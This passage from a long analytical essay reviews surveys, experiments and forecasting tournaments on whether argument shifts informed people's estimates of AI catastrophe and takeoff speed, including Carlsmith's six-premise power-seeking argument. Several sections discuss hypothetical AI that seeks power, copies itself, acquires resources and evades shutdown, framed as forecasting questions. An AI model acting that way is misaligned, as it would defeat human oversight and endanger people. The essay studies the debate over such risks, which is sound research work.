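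The average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. But 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The results depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change (points) |
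|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the topic before.)

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to judge the counterarguments, but they call the result tentative because the group is so small. Among people who knew "a great deal", 22% raised their estimate. If experts were equally likely to do so, a group of ten would still include nobody who did about one time in twelve. The two groups combined are more informative. Of those 42 people, seven raised their estimate, three lowered it and 32 kept it the same, so about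 a quarter of the informed listeners changed their answer.

Even that figure is hard to interpret. Some people change their answer to a question like this within an hour for no particular reason, and the event had no control group of comparable people who answered twice without hearing the talk. The figure could also miss real changes, since the ranges were up to 20 points wide and someone who went from 42% to 58% would count as unchanged.

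Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This means that 29 upward moves out of 35 would be 3,734 times as probable if people moved up at that rate as they would be if up and down were equally likely. The ratio shows that the upward direction was not luck, but not that argument caused it, because a wish to please the speaker would have pushed answers the same way. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

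Kestin and Soares also took part in the event they were studying, and one of them has spent years arguing for the conclusion that the audience moved towards. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who found the arguments new and striking may have rated their earlier familiarity lower than they would have before the event, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

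The format was only partly two-sided. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could respond to each one, and no opponent argued the other side. The audience became more worried, and its average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The increase in confidence was largest among people who had known little beforehand.

The gap between newcomers' and experts' estimates also grew over the event, although both groups had listened to the same arguments for an hour. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's familiarity with the arguments and the estimates they gave beforehand. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates.

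### Experiments with one-sided messages

Several researchers have compared people who read a message about AI risk with people who did not, which can separate the effect of the message from ordinary changes in people's answers. But none of these experiments gave readers both sides, so they measure how much hearing one side can change someone's views.

The most useful experiment for the takeoff question is also the oldest. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) describes an experiment on about 3,000 readers of Alexander's blog. The last digit of their birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Readers then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10. About half had answered the same questions before reading, and Alexander found that these readers changed in the same way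 as the rest.

Concern about AI risk rose by half a point on average. The four essays' effects differed statistically significantly from the placebo's but not from one another's. Readers also estimated how likely human-level AI was to become superintelligent within a year, which is close to a question about fast takeoff. Their average answer rose from 4.8 to 5.2. For superintelligence within 30 years, the average stayed at 7.3. The essays therefore slightly raised expectations of a fast takeoff without changing expectations of superintelligence eventually. Alexander didn't report the placebo group's answers to these questions separately, so the takeoff result is less secure than the one for concern.

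Alexander asked his readers again a month later, and about two-thirds of the rise in concern remained. This is the only measurement here that shows whether a change lasted. But only 2,347 people took the second survey, compared with 3,627 for the first, and those who came back may have been the more interested ones. A commenter also suggested that readers who liked Alexander might have agreed a little more out of politeness.

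The sample was unusually well informed. About 60% of readers had at least a fairly good knowledge of the debate, and only about 2% had never heard of it. The 38% with only "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, which Alexander thought too close to the overall average of 0.5 to count as a real difference. But if 38% of readers moved by 0.8 and the overall average was 0.5, the others must have moved by only about 0.3. This is the same pattern as at Harvard, although noise could explain some of it. Well-informed readers still moved, by about a thirtieth of the scale.

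In a more recent experiment, described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after spending a few minutes on one of four randomly assigned readings. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose text described a dramatic near future. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. People became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

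Field sees this as support for the idea that experts hold robust and coherent worldviews, which is close to the explanatory claim. But the experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Alexander found.

Many of Field's experts were not informed readers either. They knew machine learning well, but 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. That idea is basic to the case for worrying about AI. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, a good introduction should have changed more minds than his readings did,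 although five minutes is very little time. Some respondents explained why the readings hadn't convinced them. One objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph, because the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors.

Experiments on the general public are much larger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect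 in the third experiment was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi compared groups and asked each participant only once, so their figures can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

Longer texts also change the public's opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read packets of articles. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. This packet changed their opinions substantially. Everyone in the analysis had passed a comprehension test, so inattentive reading can't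 explain why the wording of the other packets mattered so little.

Campaigners have also run tests. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that talk of extinction mobilises the public less than talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and poorer mental health. They wanted to know what makes people act, rather than what makes them revise a probability.

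### Did informed people stay where they were?

Nearly all the changes were small. The average shift was about 4% of the scale on Metaculus and on Alexander's takeoff question, about 6% at Harvard and in the headline experiments, and 11% in Harth's survey. The scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but nothing suggests that a typical person switches sides after a single text or evening.

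People also tended to move towards whichever side did most of the arguing. The descriptive claim is about people who take in strong cases for both sides, so a one-sided experiment can't refute it, because the opposing case might have moved the same readers back. But the one-sided experiments do show that some arguments can shift people's opinions about AI. If readers of both cases finish where they started, it is probably because the two cases offset each other rather than because the readers' opinions are fixed.

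Only the two public debates came close to giving both sides an equal hearing, and only totals were recorded, not each person's answers. Those totals are consistent with nearly everyone keeping their view, but also with many people switching in both directions. No one has yet given informed readers equally strong cases for fast and slow takeoff, recorded each person's probability, compared them with people who read neither case, and asked again some weeks later.

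On the available evidence, informed people probably do change their views sometimes. Harth's readers changed theirs on the takeoff dispute, a quarter of the well-informed listeners at Harvard changed their answers, and Alexander's mostly well-informed readers kept most of their added concern for a month. But the results suggest that most informed people stay roughly where they were after one more round of argument, as three-quarters of the well-informed listeners at Harvard did. The support for this, however, comes almost entirely from questions about catastrophe. On takeoff speed, the best before-and-after evidence is 35 people who rated themselves in a comment thread, and they changed their views more than any other group.

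## Do experts converge when they argue with each other for weeks?

People who attend a debate or read an essay spend about an hour with views they may have rejected for years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two studies that gave participants much longer. In 2022, experts and skilled forecasters argued for four months in a tournament, and in 2023, 22 people argued about AI for eight weeks. Both studies were mainly about existential catastrophe, but the second also collected some forecasts relevant to takeoff.

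### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Just over half were *superforecasters*, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on particular dangers, such as nuclear war or disease, and only about 30 of them were experts on AI.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and everyone revised again. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage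 and wrote more than five million words in all.

The organisers could not easily reward accurate forecasts, because nobody would survive to collect a prize for predicting human extinction, and the answers to questions about 2100 won't be known for decades. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, they gave prizes for good written reasoning and used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about dates after 2030. Under this method, forecasters also predict what other participants will say, and those who come closest score highest. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, had argued for it with colleagues in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The method gives forecasters a reason to learn how the other side thinks, but it rewards them for predicting opinions that could all be wrong.

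Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median AI expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in population to below 5,000 people. The median superforecaster finished at 0.38%. Moving someone from the lower figure to the higher would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8.

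Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the AI experts were not gloomier about every danger. The groups also expected advanced AI at fairly similar times, 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They were much further apart on economic growth. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%. This question was the most closely related to takeoff, since even Christiano's slow version requires growth of about 19% a year. Too few people answered such questions at both the start and the end for Karger to say whether argument had narrowed the gap.

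### Too many questions, too little time

Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, doubted that the participants had really absorbed the arguments. He wrote that many of them were new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that about two months of discussing it alongside a dozen other topics probably isn't enough for even a smart person to take it in.

He relied partly on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He would have preferred to concentrate on when AI would become dangerous and on the takeoff question of how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery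 how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which made the problem seem solvable. But he suspected that the same person had several similar doubts that they never discussed.

If Alexander was right, many participants were not informed readers, and their failure to converge is weak evidence for the descriptive claim. Alexander himself was an informed reader, and the tournament lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to 20–25%, which amounts to treating the results as evidence with a likelihood ratio of between 0.5 and 0.7. He moved because so many capable people disagreed with him. He thought the sceptics' reasons, as McCluskey reported them, were poor, and he would have moved further without them. The groups have since been about equally accurate on near-term questions, according to the Forecasting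 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their record gives little help in deciding which group to defer to.

### Eight weeks on one dispute

By the time Alexander wrote, the institute had run a study that tested his objection. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in a 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement and what would settle it.

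The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as either extinction before 2100 or a collapse that began by then and kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

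The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers paid for up to ten hours a week. They asked the sceptics to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The rest of the debate was on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the discussion turned hostile.

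Rosenberg and colleagues set out four possible explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
- They had different worldviews, and these affected much more than their opinions about AI.

The estimates of existential catastrophe changed as follows.

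| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Almost all of the narrowing came from the concerned group. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move in a clear direction. The two groups remained far apart in odds. Moving the median sceptic to the concerned group's median would have taken a likelihood ratio of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end.

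### What moved the estimates

Although these medians look stable, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error. So many changes appear to count against the descriptive claim. But many of them were small, nobody asked the participants again months later, and there was no comparison group that reconsidered its estimates for eight weeks without debating.

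Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the way governments and the public were starting to respond to GPT-4, which had come out shortly before the study began. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted so far that a slowdown in AI research looked more feasible. Another went from 25% to 20%, the same change as the group's median, because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had come to think it more likely that AI would take control without destroying humanity. The sixth gave no reason.

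If upward and downward moves were equally likely, six people would all move the same way only about one time in 32. So the concerned group's decline was probably real, but at most two or three of its members seem to have moved because of anything said in the debate. The sceptics hardly moved as a group, although they spent more than twice as long on the project and had much more of the other side's material to read.

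Small or ambiguous changes are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory. Many of those collaborations produced new experiments, whereas the people arguing about AI had only existing evidence and forecasts.

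The choice of participants could have biased the result in either direction. The sceptics had already spent four months in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, so the researchers had selected people whom the arguments had already failed to persuade. They had also looked for concerned participants who could present that side's case clearly, and such people may be unusually committed to it. Both choices make convergence less likely. But people picked for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones the next time, which would look like convergence even if nobody had learned anything.

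Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. (It did not fund the tournament, according to a recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting Persuasion Tournament*.) Its staff therefore strongly influenced who represented the concerned side, and other concerned experts might have argued differently. It is less clear how a funder concerned about AI would have benefited from a finding that sceptics stayed sceptical.

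Each group had only 11 people, so replacing one or two recruits could have changed the medians considerably, but it would not have closed a gap this large. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group, 2.4%, was still above the highest in the sceptical group, 2%.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared what people wrote about their own side with what their opponents wrote about it.

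Each side understood the other's arguments well. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong at once, that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants saw AI progress as very fast, thought giving AI the right goals was technically difficult, and expected competition to make developers careless. The sceptics could also explain instrumental convergence, which most of the machine learning specialists in Field's survey had at best heard of.

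However, two headings from the sceptics' own arguments are missing from the researchers' list of arguments that the concerned group attributed to the sceptics. They are that 2100 is too soon for AI to be so dangerous, and that there is little evidence that AI would want to harm people. Some concerned participants did mention related points, such as how long firms would take to adopt AI. But it is striking that timing was not more prominent, since it turned out to be one of the largest differences between the two groups.

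The test was also fairly easy. Someone can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and the researchers judged the summaries themselves instead of giving them to independent readers. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed for lack of engagement or understanding. Karger rejected the idea in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, and said he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. No one has tried 1,000 hours, so there is also no evidence that they would still have disagreed. But the study answers most of Alexander's objection. The participants knew the arguments, had eight weeks to discuss one subject,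 and could describe the opposing view reasonably well, yet their views remained far apart.

### Measuring what an answer would be worth

The participants searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute, because future events might bring the groups together even if arguments did not. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions that people spent about ten minutes each forecasting, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. All but one of the questions would have an answer by about 2030.

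Rosenberg and colleagues rated each crux by its *value of information*, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their own estimate. It uses a standard formula for the distance between an old probability *p* and a new one *q*:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The distance is zero if the probability stays the same, and it grows as the two move apart. (The figures here use logarithms to base 10.) The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

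value of information = P(yes) × *D*(estimate if yes, estimate now) + P(no) × *D*(estimate if no, estimate now)

In the report's example, someone gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance and finds a crux with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). The distance from 25% is 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no. The value of information is the weighted average of these distances, 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.0127.

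That number can be compared with the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is the most any question could provide. For someone who puts the probability at 25%, this maximum is 0.244, so the crux in the example is worth about 5% of it. For at least half of the concerned participants, the best crux in the study was worth about 5% of the maximum or more. The corresponding figure for the sceptics was nearly 10%, but their maximum was much smaller, because someone who is already almost sure has little left to learn.

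Five per cent is more than it sounds. On average, the person in the example would change their estimate by 7.5 percentage points, nearly a third of its original value. Most of the time the answer would be no and the estimate would rise by less than five points, but one time in five it would fall by almost 19.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be very informative to one person without bringing two people together. Rosenberg and colleagues measured convergence with the *value of discrimination*, which is how much closer two people's estimates should be, on average, once they know the answer. They add the distance in both directions to get the disagreement between two estimates:

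*J*(*a*, *b*) = *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*)

value of discrimination = *J* now − [P(yes) × *J* if yes + P(no) × *J* if no]

The two people should end up closer if the value is positive and further apart if it is negative. Since they usually disagree about P(yes), the researchers used the geometric mean of the two people's odds as a compromise.

The question that did best was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could, in the wild, copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and evade being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, no other question was a better crux. The report works through one pair with a typical result, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

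| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Under the compromise, the chance of a yes is about 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by these probabilities gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. Measured by *J*, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%.

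The effect is small because Yael's current estimate already accounts for both possibilities. If Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes is correct, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as today. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, which puts the compromise probability about nine points below Yael's. Yael's two possible later estimates are 11 points apart, so this lowers the expected gap by 9% of 11, or about one point.

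Resolving a crux can close most of the gap between two people only if they disagree strongly about whether something will happen but agree about what it would imply for their forecasts. In a hypothetical example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to below 1% if it did not. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so they would almost agree once they knew whether it had happened.

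For Blake and Yael, by contrast, a yes would widen the gap, because it would alarm Yael and barely change Blake's view. They would move closer only if METR found nothing, and then only because Yael became less worried.

The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Anyone at 0.1% must think such a large increase unlikely, because a more than 10% chance of ever reaching 1% would already put their current estimate above 0.1%.

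These calculations treat each crux separately. The researchers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might close much more of the gap than the figures for any one of them suggest. The forecasts may also hide different interpretations of the same event. A worried person told that an AI had resisted being shut down might picture it defeating a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture something that barely met the definition. Even within the concerned group, some thought a yes on the capabilities question would mean danger was coming sooner, while others found it reassuring that evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

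### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would raise the chance of AI extinction to at least 5%. For the concerned participants, it was whether three out of five named AI safety researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say that they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their estimates at all. One wrote that there was little reason to follow these researchers if they changed their minds, since they thought so differently and had failed to convince him or her.

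This may be more than group loyalty, because when someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something important. But if each side trusts only its own experts, a change of mind on one side will not spread to the other.

Two of the questions were closely related to takeoff. One was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best AI performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. The concerned group gave this about a 15% chance and the sceptics 2%. Nearly everyone thought such a fall would be a bad sign, since it would probably mean AI was improving itself. By one measure, this was the second-best question for bringing the groups together.

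The other question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant put the probability at 43% and the median sceptic at 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic. Yet learning the answer would be expected to push the groups further apart, because participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some argued that AI able to produce so much wealth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others argued that growth on that scale would mean people had AI under control.

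### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' answers were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
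| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the probability of serious harm at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition of harm, and the rest comes from the longer period. For harm before 2100, the concerned group's estimate was less than five times the sceptics' under the wider definition, but more than 150 times theirs for existential catastrophe. The tournament shows a similar pattern. In a follow-up survey, participants imagined that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The experts then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For extinction by 2200, their estimates were 7% and 3%.

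Both groups in the collaboration also thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

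This is the closest the collaboration came to a forecast of takeoff speed. The sceptics expected very capable AI this century, but they typically expected another 350 years or more to pass before it took over from people. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. These reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions will slow AI down. Much of the apparent disagreement about extinction was therefore about how quickly capable AI would change the world. Rosenberg and colleagues report only one set of answers to the question about dates, so we cannot tell whether eight weeks of argument brought the two groups closer on it.

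### Different starting points, or a search for support?

Karger thinks the evidence counts against two of the four explanations, poor engagement and different expectations for 2030. He thinks it supports the other two, different long-term expectations and different worldviews.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought of what happened to other large mammals when humans reached their continents. They were also more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. Each side's conclusions about AI follow naturally from its starting point, as the explanatory claim would predict. But this part of the study rests mostly on the researchers' reading of what participants wrote, and "worldview" can become a label for any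 disagreement that other explanations don't account for.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation: participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the near future. But an unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is very powerful would show the same pattern.

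Their other evidence, which is harder to explain away, is that the same people overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run, although reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to get this right. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This suggests that some of the most worried experts had spent four months in the tournament without learning how few people agreed with them, but five people are too few to show that understanding opponents makes anyone less worried.

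## How far apart do careful readers of the same argument end up?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, broke the case for worrying about AI into six premises and gave each a probability. Open Philanthropy then asked reviewers to do the same, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. People in a long debate may still disagree at the end partly because they heard different arguments, but that is a much weaker explanation for the reviewers' disagreement because they had all read the same report.

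### The six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do if they gained power over people. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, and all concern what happens by 2070.

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
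2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith includes any drastic reduction in how good humanity's future could be (95%).

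The total is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

Carlsmith's 5% estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Two reviewers who gave 1% and 10% therefore differed no more than his own central estimates did. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Going from 5% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

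### What the reviewers concluded

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes the answers of twelve reviewers who allowed publication. An academic economist declined. The median total probability was just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's own. Two reviewers' totals were below 0.001%, two were around 0.5%, three were between 2% and 3.5%, and the other five were 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and over 77%. Even without the two lowest, moving the least worried reviewer to the most worried reviewer's estimate would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 800.

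The reviewers gave their estimates only after reading the report, so the estimates alone don't show whether it changed their views. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, described how his views had changed in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He had published criticisms of the classic arguments for AI risk, but he found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject and agreed with a large portion of it. He said the section on why people might use AI systems they know to be misaligned changed his views most, though his estimate after reading the report was still only 0.4%. He thought other sections would have changed his views too if he had not already met many of the points in earlier drafts and in conversations with Carlsmith.

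Seeing Carlsmith's published numbers may have moved some reviewers towards his answer. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding that he had given the fourth premise too low a probability. Some readers could evidently reach a similar total independently, but the reviewers can't show how common that is, because there were only a dozen of them and Open Philanthropy chose them.

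### Which premises divided them

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and revised their answers. The table compares their final medians with the answers of Carlsmith and ten of the reviewers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
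| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 50–100% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 15–90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 20–95% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 50–100% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 0.4–77% | 1% |

(The reviewers' column leaves out the two lowest totals. One reviewer gave no figure for the last premise.)

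The reviewers disagreed substantially about every premise except the second and the sixth, where their answers were within a factor of two. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom the table omits, gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth. Multiplied together, those two answers are 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, although Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith of the first and last premises. But his overall estimate was only five percentage points below Carlsmith's.

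Readers can end up far apart without giving such extreme answers. Garfinkel and Lifland disagreed by a factor of five on one premise and by much less on the rest.

| Premise | Garfinkel | Lifland | Lifland's answer ÷ Garfinkel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 30% | 65% | 2.2 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
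| 5. Humanity loses power | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.4% | 30% | 74 |

If two people differ by a factor of two on each of six premises, always in the same direction, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 64. Garfinkel and Lifland are close to that pattern. Even if they had agreed completely about the third premise, their largest dispute, their overall estimates would still have differed by a factor of 15.

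Garfinkel explained his low estimate on that premise by comparing planes with trousers. Engineers must take great care to keep planes from crashing, but no sensible way of making trousers produces an explosive pair. He thought it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers. Carlsmith replied that many people expect power-seeking to be a natural failure for a system that plans, because of instrumental convergence, and that if this is false then "things are really looking up". Their estimates did not converge, but the exchange identified what they would have to settle first.

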